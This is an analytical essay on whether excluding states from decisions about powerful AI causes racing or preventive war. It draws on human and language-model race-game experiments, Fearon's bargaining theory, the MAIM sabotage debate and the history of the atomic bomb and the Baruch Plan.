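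A race can also cause secrecy and exclusion, so finding them together doesn't show that exclusion caused the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Officials determined not to fall behind a rival may accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI, and they have an obvious reason not to ask the public about it. The atomic bomb project is the best-known case in which historians have to work out whether exclusion caused the race or resulted from it.

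### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round:

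| Your choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only winners, including those who tied, could lose points for having chosen Unsafe. A winner who chose it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. Choosing it in half the rounds halved that chance.

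From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. How much risk people liked to take, as measured in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict their choices in the race.

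The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after those predictions failed. In the clearest result, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind had a smaller effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

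That second result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and lost it when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. It also depends on players' previous choice. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, adding up the published coefficients suggests that being *ahead* was associated with more Unsafe choices. The researchers warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but weaker evidence than the title suggests that falling behind makes them reckless.

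The rules also encouraged losing players to gamble, because the penalty applied only to winners. A player who was behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up. A real AI disaster might kill the losers too, which should make them more careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human rate, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Opponents' moves affected some models much more than others. In statistical predictions of the next choice, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for humans and 51% for Claude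 Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were often ahead because they had already chosen Unsafe a lot, and the same problem could distort the human results. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

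Risk-taking didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors, although Armstrong and colleagues' model might lead one to expect it to. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is weak evidence against Armstrong and colleagues' model, since there were only ten races at each combination of group size and risk level, and the points available per round changed with the number of players.

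It is also doubtful whether language models follow the game well enough for their choices to mean much. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The human experiment deserves much more weight as a guide to how people behave in a race.

Neither experiment varied whether the loser had a say. The winner collected points and the game ended, so there was no later decision for the loser to influence. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that a rival and a small cash prize are enough to make people take risks. That fits the view that companies race for profit, but it doesn't rule out exclusion as another cause.

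A direct test would give the winner a further decision that affects both players, such as whether to gamble their earnings. In one version the winner would decide alone, in a second the loser could argue against the gamble, and in a third the loser could veto it. The prize would have to be the same in all three, so that any difference came from the loser's say. If Critch and Krueger are right, people should choose Unsafe least often when they know the loser will have a veto.

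## Why might a state that is left out attack first?

A state that expects to lose the race could also attack the leader before the leader finishes. This would be a *preventive war*, which a state starts now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Such a war could do far more immediate harm than unsafe racing, but it is harder to explain, because war usually leaves both sides worse off.

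*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that there should nearly always be a peaceful deal that leaves both states better off than war, because war destroys something. In its example, two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same goes for states, as long as they can divide whatever they are fighting over and their leaders don't enjoy gambling.

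So for two states to go to war, something must stop them from making a deal, even if they want the same thing or one feels threatened. Fearon grants that some leaders are irrational and that others leave their citizens to bear the losses of war, but asks why even careful leaders who take all those losses into account might fight.

One reason is that states know things about their own strength that their enemies don't, and have reasons to lie about them. If both players were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 would give them both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan couldn't just announce that its forces were better than the Russians thought, because the Russians wouldn't have believed it, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

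States can also fight when neither side is hiding anything, because of a *commitment problem*, in which they fail to reach a deal because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. Fearon argues that this problem, rather than a shift in power alone, causes preventive war. A rising state has every reason to offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but nobody can make it keep its promises once it is strong.

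### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, such as influence over a region, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. One of them is building a powerful AI system and won't share control of it. The excluded state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 10% chance once its rival has the system.

| | Before the system is ready | Afterwards |
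|---|---|---|
| Excluded state's chance of winning | 50% | 10% |
| Value of war to the excluded state | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Value of war to its rival | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Share the excluded state can get in a deal | 40 to 60 | 0 to 20 |

Once the rival has the system, it won't accept less than the 80 it could expect from a war, so the excluded state can get at most 20. The rival may sincerely promise it 50 today, but will have no reason to keep that promise after getting the system. The excluded state can expect 40 from a war now, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent even split, which would give each of them 50 instead of 40.

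According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This argument can apply to the excluded state even if it neither fears invasion nor thinks its rival is malicious.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. If both sides care enough about the future, they fight when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what they would save today by not fighting. Here the value of war to the rival rises from 40 to 80, a shift of 40. The surplus is only 20, because the prize is worth 100 and each state could expect 40 from a war today. The shift is larger than the surplus, so any promise the rival would later want to keep offers too little to prevent war.

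The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them can remove the motive for war:

- **The shift is large.** If the excluded state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, it could still get up to 50 in a later deal, so it could afford to wait. With these costs, war becomes unavoidable only if its chance falls below 30%.
- **The shift is fast.** A rival with enough time could pay in advance. If the years before the system arrives account for a quarter of the prize's total value, the rival could hand over all 25. The excluded state could still hope for about 15 of the remaining 75, which would bring it to the 40 it needs.
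- **War is fairly cheap.** If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, it would be worth 30 to the excluded state now, and a later deal could give it just as much.
- **The excluded state is sure that the system will work.** Suppose it expects 20 if the system works and 50 if it doesn't. Waiting is then better than war as long as the system has less than a one in three chance of working.
- **The attack settles the matter.** An attack that only delays the system by two years is worth much less than 40.

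These figures also assume that the excluded state gets the best possible deal in later bargaining. In Fearon's model, the stronger state makes all the demands and leaves the weaker one with no more than it could expect from fighting, which is zero here. Under those terms, the excluded state has a stronger motive to attack.

In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Even so, he doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear mainly made them more willing to risk war.

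### Why a hearing is not enough

In the worked example, consulting the excluded state doesn't remove this motive for war. However often the rival consults it before finishing the system, the excluded state can still get at most 20 afterwards. Guaranteeing it a lasting share of at least 40 would remove the motive, as would keeping its chance of winning from falling below 30%.

Binding shared control could do either of these things. It could also be in the rising state's interest because, as Fearon points out, a state can escape attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting the others take some in compensation. In the example, the rival expects only 40 from a war but would keep 60 if it could bind itself to give up 40.

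Talking might help more when the problem is missing information, but even there Fearon is pessimistic. He analyses a game in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how bad its opponent thinks a war would be. He then lets the opponent speak first, with no penalty for what it says. The demand and the risk of war stay the same, at least if the first state doesn't choose its demand at random. The opponent would say whatever got it the lowest demand, so the first state learns nothing useful.

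This weakens the case that consultation prevents war, although consultation can involve more than talk. A state that lets foreign inspectors see its AI projects gives them evidence that it can't easily fake. If the excluded state wrongly believes it is about to be dominated, this evidence could remove its reason to attack. If its belief is correct, the evidence would presumably make an attack more likely.

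In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The state's aims could also change, because new leaders take over or the current ones find they like having so much power.

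Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would spend it too, and would have even more to gain from not being attacked before it was ready to dominate everyone. A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise may work better. In the worked example, a rival that had promised the excluded state 40 would need to deposit at least 20, and up to 40 if it could otherwise take the whole prize. It isn't obvious who could keep such a deposit safe from the most powerful state in the world.

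Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make domination impossible, such as AI systems that can't or won't help with it. Adversaries would have to check the systems they knew about and confirm there were no secret ones, which nobody can yet do reliably. But Patell and Guest think weaker reassurance might be enough in practice, because adversaries will probably doubt that AI can give anyone such overwhelming power, or that the United States would abuse it. Reassurance only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. Private diplomatic assurances would count for little on their own, though regular talks could show whether stronger measures were working.

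### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They expect powerful states to disrupt any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence. They think this threat could deter everyone from trying, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

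The commitment problem is central to their case. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would not reassure Russia. They add that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stopping or copying the leader. They hope states will instead use limited sabotage and gradually replace it with agreed inspections.

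Much of the dispute is about whether any state could gain such a large advantage. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems that do AI research without human help could turn a short lead into a huge one. The leading companies plan to build such systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja think no government can base its security on the hope that the companies will fail.

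Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the military balance this much. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to protect a country from nuclear retaliation. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, and thousands of things would have to go right in a plan nobody could test. A state that can still destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's AI is. He concludes that being first to AGI doesn't bring the kind of military advantage that would justify an attack.

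This is a strong objection when both states have nuclear weapons. In the worked example, that would mean the excluded state's position doesn't collapse later and the losses from a war now are far greater than 10. The objection doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, but few of those could attack a superpower anyway. It also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller of the think tank RAND argues in the same collection that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

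Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a trap in deciding whether to tell governments how powerful AI might become: leaders who understand the stakes may be more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy. If this is right, even informing governments, the lowest form of involvement, could make war more likely.

Critics also doubt that states could see a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis objects that the last steps to superintelligence could take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections those steps take months or years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025),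 think the arrangement would be stable only while AI projects remained easy to see and sabotage. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. They also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still slow a determined rival and push it towards less dangerous methods. They also argue that premature attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal.

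Hendrycks and Khoja have a point, since the commitment problem existed before they wrote about it. But their proposal could still make attacks more likely. They want international norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" such projects, which would reduce the political backlash against an attacker. Sabotage also harms both sides less than war does. If each side lost 2 instead of 10 from an attack in the worked example, the excluded state would have even more reason to strike first. But the attack would do far less damage, provided that the other side didn't retaliate with something worse.

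### What has happened since

Most of the later work is about how to weaken the motive for an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that attacks on it achieve less.

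In the worked example, resilience would make waiting the better choice for the excluded state. If it had only a 25% chance of winning now, war would be worth 15 to it, less than the 20 it could still get by waiting. But a state that sees defences going up may attack before they are ready. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

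Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that the risk is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

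That second finding matters a lot for the claim that exclusion leads to conflict. If it is right, the state most likely to attack is the one that already has the technology and wants to keep others from getting it, and the excluded state would be the victim. Sharing control could prevent this kind of war too, but only if the leading state agreed to give up its monopoly, which a state willing to fight for one probably wouldn't do.

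American analysts now discuss military strikes openly. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the report *Superpowers and AGI*. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (*美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項*, 2026), it advises working out in advance when and how to stop China from reaching AGI first, with options ranging from diplomacy to strikes on data centres. Stokes, an Obama-era security adviser (Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026), acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war.

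William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland. He said he wanted to deter an attack, not to encourage a war. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, but if leaders on both sides reasoned this way, a limited strike could quickly turn into a war between nuclear powers. Stokes's report also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and according to 蕃新聞, the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

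### How often do states strike first?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a statistical study of such attacks from 1941 to 2000, including ones that governments seriously considered but didn't carry out. They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests were far apart. A shift in power therefore matters more when the countries are already enemies.

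Many attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had already begun. Allied forces attacked Germany's source of heavy water in Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 are the best-known exceptions. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and none of them suffered a military strike on its programme before it had the bomb. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

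Attacks have increased recently. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Ongoing negotiations between Iran and the United States did not prevent the bombing. Another conflict between the two countries followed in 2026, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres are therefore already military targets, although Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

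These cases are weak evidence that excluded states attack. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq and Iran, and Israel almost certainly did when it struck Iraq, Syria and Iran. Both were trying to keep a weaker enemy from catching up, much as Burdette and Demelash would expect. A state without the technology would be taking a very different gamble if it attacked a stronger state that was about to get it. Clear nuclear examples of such an attack are hard to find.

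Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro suggested a reason these wars are rare in a 2014 article, *Known Unknowns*. Large, rapid shifts in power usually come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, so there is neither a shift nor a war. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before its enemies can react, and they may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme.

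Suppose the rival in the worked example starts with half the prize, or 50. If it builds its system openly, the excluded state attacks and the rival ends up with 40, less than the 50 it would keep by not building. If it builds in secret and succeeds, it gets at least 80. Secrecy is therefore worth trying unless the excluded state has at least a 75% chance of detecting the project in time to attack.

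This explanation is less reassuring about AI than about nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what the models inside it can do. More importantly, companies build AI because they expect to make money from it, and governments want the economic growth. A state might give up a bomb to avoid a war, but giving up a technology that much of its economy depended on would be much harder. The threat of an attack might therefore fail to stop the shift in power, even if everyone saw the shift coming.

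### Cooling the planet alone

Climate engineering could cause a different kind of conflict. One fairly rich state could probably afford to cool the planet by itself, and the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 2015 that this lets the state that wants the most cooling decide for everyone. If three states want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, and each can add cooling but not remove it, all three get 1.5. Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem and proposed that countries vote on the amount, with a supermajority required for additional cooling. In 2018, Andy Parker, Joshua Horton and David Keith considered whether states that wanted less cooling could counteract it, for example by releasing gases that warm the planet. They thought this ability might discourage a state from acting alone and push everyone to negotiate, but it could also lead to a dangerous contest over the climate.

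The commitment problem is probably weaker for solar geoengineering than for AI. Cooling the planet gives a state little military advantage, and reflective particles high in the atmosphere fall out within a year or two. A country that dislikes the result can therefore wait, measure the effects and bargain again from about the same position. If the cooling seemed to cause a drought, the country might attack the aircraft that spread the particles, but its aim would be to stop a harm it was already suffering.

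## Did secrecy about the atomic bomb cause the nuclear arms race?

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of whether deciding on world-altering technology without broad input leads to conflict. A few people decided to build and use it, and they tried to hide it from their strongest rival, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Excluding the Soviet Union may well have made the arms race faster and more bitter, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The Soviet Union started its own project in 1942, its spies got around much of the secrecy, and Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans told him.

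### Who knew

According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government released six days after Hiroshima, five people set policy for the American atomic bomb project under President Franklin Roosevelt in December 1941. They were Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Manhattan Project, as it became known, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares it in size to the American car industry. Managers told most of these workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs.

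Congress funded the Manhattan Project with almost no knowledge of it. Its leaders passed $800 million in secret, and only seven or eight members knew, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. But Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, noted that other members had heard a good deal from their constituents. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that when Senator Harry Truman asked about the unexplained spending, Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation.

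On 1 June 1945, a committee of officials and science administrators, advised by four physicists, unanimously recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, according to The Spectator (1959). Truman, who had become president in April, made the decision, relying on a few senior advisers. The public learned of the bomb on 6 August, the day it destroyed Hiroshima.

Britain was partly included in the American bomb project. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped to persuade Roosevelt to pursue one. Britain lacked the resources to build a bomb in wartime, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to join the project. Under a 1943 agreement, neither country could use the bomb on anyone else without the other's consent. This formally gave Britain shared control, but Britain hardly used it. On 4 July 1945, it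 gave blanket consent to atomic attacks on Japan, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes.

The Americans told the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, almost nothing about the bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary remembered Stalin saying only "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered that he only nodded.

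Stalin already knew about the project. The Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), with the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what Soviet spies found out. The British report reached Moscow in October 1941. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. Soviet intelligence also had a date for the first American test, though it was off by several days. Secrecy therefore hid the project from American voters much more effectively than from Stalin.

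### The warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both leaders to tell the Soviets about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security" unless countries agreed on control in time. He hoped that early consultation would build enough trust for agreement on other matters too.

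By March 1945, Bohr thought that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to be open to international control, which went far beyond announcing the bomb. It is hard to imagine Stalin's police state agreeing to that, and the American army might also have objected.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*. They agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy" and to make enquiries about Bohr to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". A week later, Bush complained to Conant that Roosevelt seemed to have settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject (Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944).

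Bush and Conant then wrote to Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They turned out to be about right. Most American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly for many years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the attempts to control the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car.

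Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent their own warning, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on 11 June 1945. They called themselves a small group of citizens aware of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They predicted that without an effective agreement, the arms race would start in earnest by the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated, and that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

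The Franck Report's best-known proposal was to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished.

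But the same scientists also argued for more secrecy if no agreement was possible. In that case, they wrote, the United States should delay any demonstration, so that other countries would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". Even these critics of secrecy thought it could slow a race down. They wanted openness mainly as a step towards an agreement.

Stimson made the clearest statement of the claim. In July 1945 he doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb before Russia became freer, but by 11 September he had changed his mind. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, warned that leaving the Soviets out would almost certainly cause "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He argued that if the Americans merely kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets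 would grow more distrustful and work harder to build a bomb.

Stimson suggested that the United States offer to stop making bombs and lock up the ones it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed never to use one unless all three governments consented, which would have given Stalin a veto. Stimson admitted that the offer was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner. He thought that mattered less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

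However, Stimson's proposal was almost the opposite of broad input. He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a proposal from a large group of countries seriously. France and China could join later, and the United Nations after that. Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred Bush's plan for talks at the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, this broader forum appealed to Byrnes partly because it postponed any need to deal directly with the Soviets on substance. Holloway finds that between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments discussed how to set up the UN talks but never what the bomb meant for the two countries.

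### The plan that Moscow refused

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how international control could function. Five consultants did the detailed work. They included David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work, while states could still run power plants and do peaceful research.

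The consultants doubted that inspections alone would be enough. If no one but the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch. Baruch changed the plan in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different one.

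| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | By the UN authority | Mostly by private companies, under UN supervision | By each country |
| Response to cheating | Other countries get a warning and have time to react | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Punishment under each country's own laws; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Given up only after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

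The Soviets had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. The first step was a survey of Soviet uranium and atomic research, and the United States would have given up little at that stage. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, told Truman that the United States was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to keep playing. The Americans could also keep making bombs during most of the process. Inspectors might find the sites that an American attack would need to hit, and some American generals did favour attacking before the Soviets had a bomb. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

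The talks failed in December 1946. Ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Americans had given up hope by mid-1946 and that both sides mainly wanted the other to take the blame. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

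The original report might not have done better. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it, but it would have put foreign officials in charge of mines on Soviet soil, and Stalin opposed even foreign inspectors. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the last stage. Perhaps any arrangement open enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

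Involving more Americans in atomic policy didn't help either, because it made it harder to give the Soviets a say. Far more people had a say in 1946 than in 1944, and the policy became less generous toward the Soviets. Much of the public believed the Soviets would need a single "atomic secret" to build a bomb, although scientists kept explaining that the basic science was already public. News of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 made sharing even less popular.

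### Would Stalin have raced anyway?

The best evidence for the claim is how quickly the Soviet project grew after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer early in 1945, and in May its leaders asked for another 400. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all atomic work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The following January, Stalin told the chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About a third of them were in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium.

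Stalin's priorities clearly changed in August 1945, when he learned that the bomb worked, that it could destroy a city, and that the United States was willing to use it. He would have learned the same things if Truman had told him everything in June and then bombed Hiroshima. Discovering that the Americans had kept a secret can't have caused the change, since he already knew that. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled Stalin saying that the project had to speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. This sounds like fear of American power, which advance notice would have done little to reduce, just as consultation alone doesn't remove the motive for preventive war.

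Stalin also had his own reasons to want a bomb. According to Holloway, he wanted the Soviet Union to be ready for another world war, which he expected in twenty or thirty years, perhaps after Germany and Japan recovered. He did not expect an American attack soon. He invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines at the same time. Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to make Stalin look less peaceful than he was.

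Historians disagree mostly about how much American choices mattered. According to a summary by the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations (SHAFR 2022), Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* traces both the bombing of Japan and the start of the arms race to decisions made at the top of the Truman administration despite scientists' cautions. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that after Hiroshima Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, which would mean the race depended more on Stalin himself than on how the Americans treated him.

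Holloway largely agreed with Bohr when he began writing *Stalin and the Bomb*, but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case and wouldn't have seen it as a common danger that called for cooperation. But he still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that both countries were working on the bomb and needed to talk about it after the war. This might have lessened the bomb's "poisonous legacy" for relations between the two countries, though he admits Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

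Stimson's offer had a better chance than Bohr's, since it gave Stalin a veto and demanded less openness. But Stimson's memorandum didn't mention inspections, so the Americans couldn't have been sure that Soviet work had stopped. Stalin could have accepted the offer, kept working in secret and tested a bomb a little later. He would probably have raced even if the Americans had included him, so excluding him probably contributed little to the arms race.

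Exclusion may still have sped up the Soviet bomb project. A Soviet leader who expected some say over American bombs might have let the project grow gradually instead of making it the country's top priority. The first test might have come some years after 1949, though nobody can say how many. But openness could also have sped up the project by giving away technical help. The Soviet secret police had *The Smyth Report* translated and 30,000 copies printed, and it proved useful to Soviet scientists.

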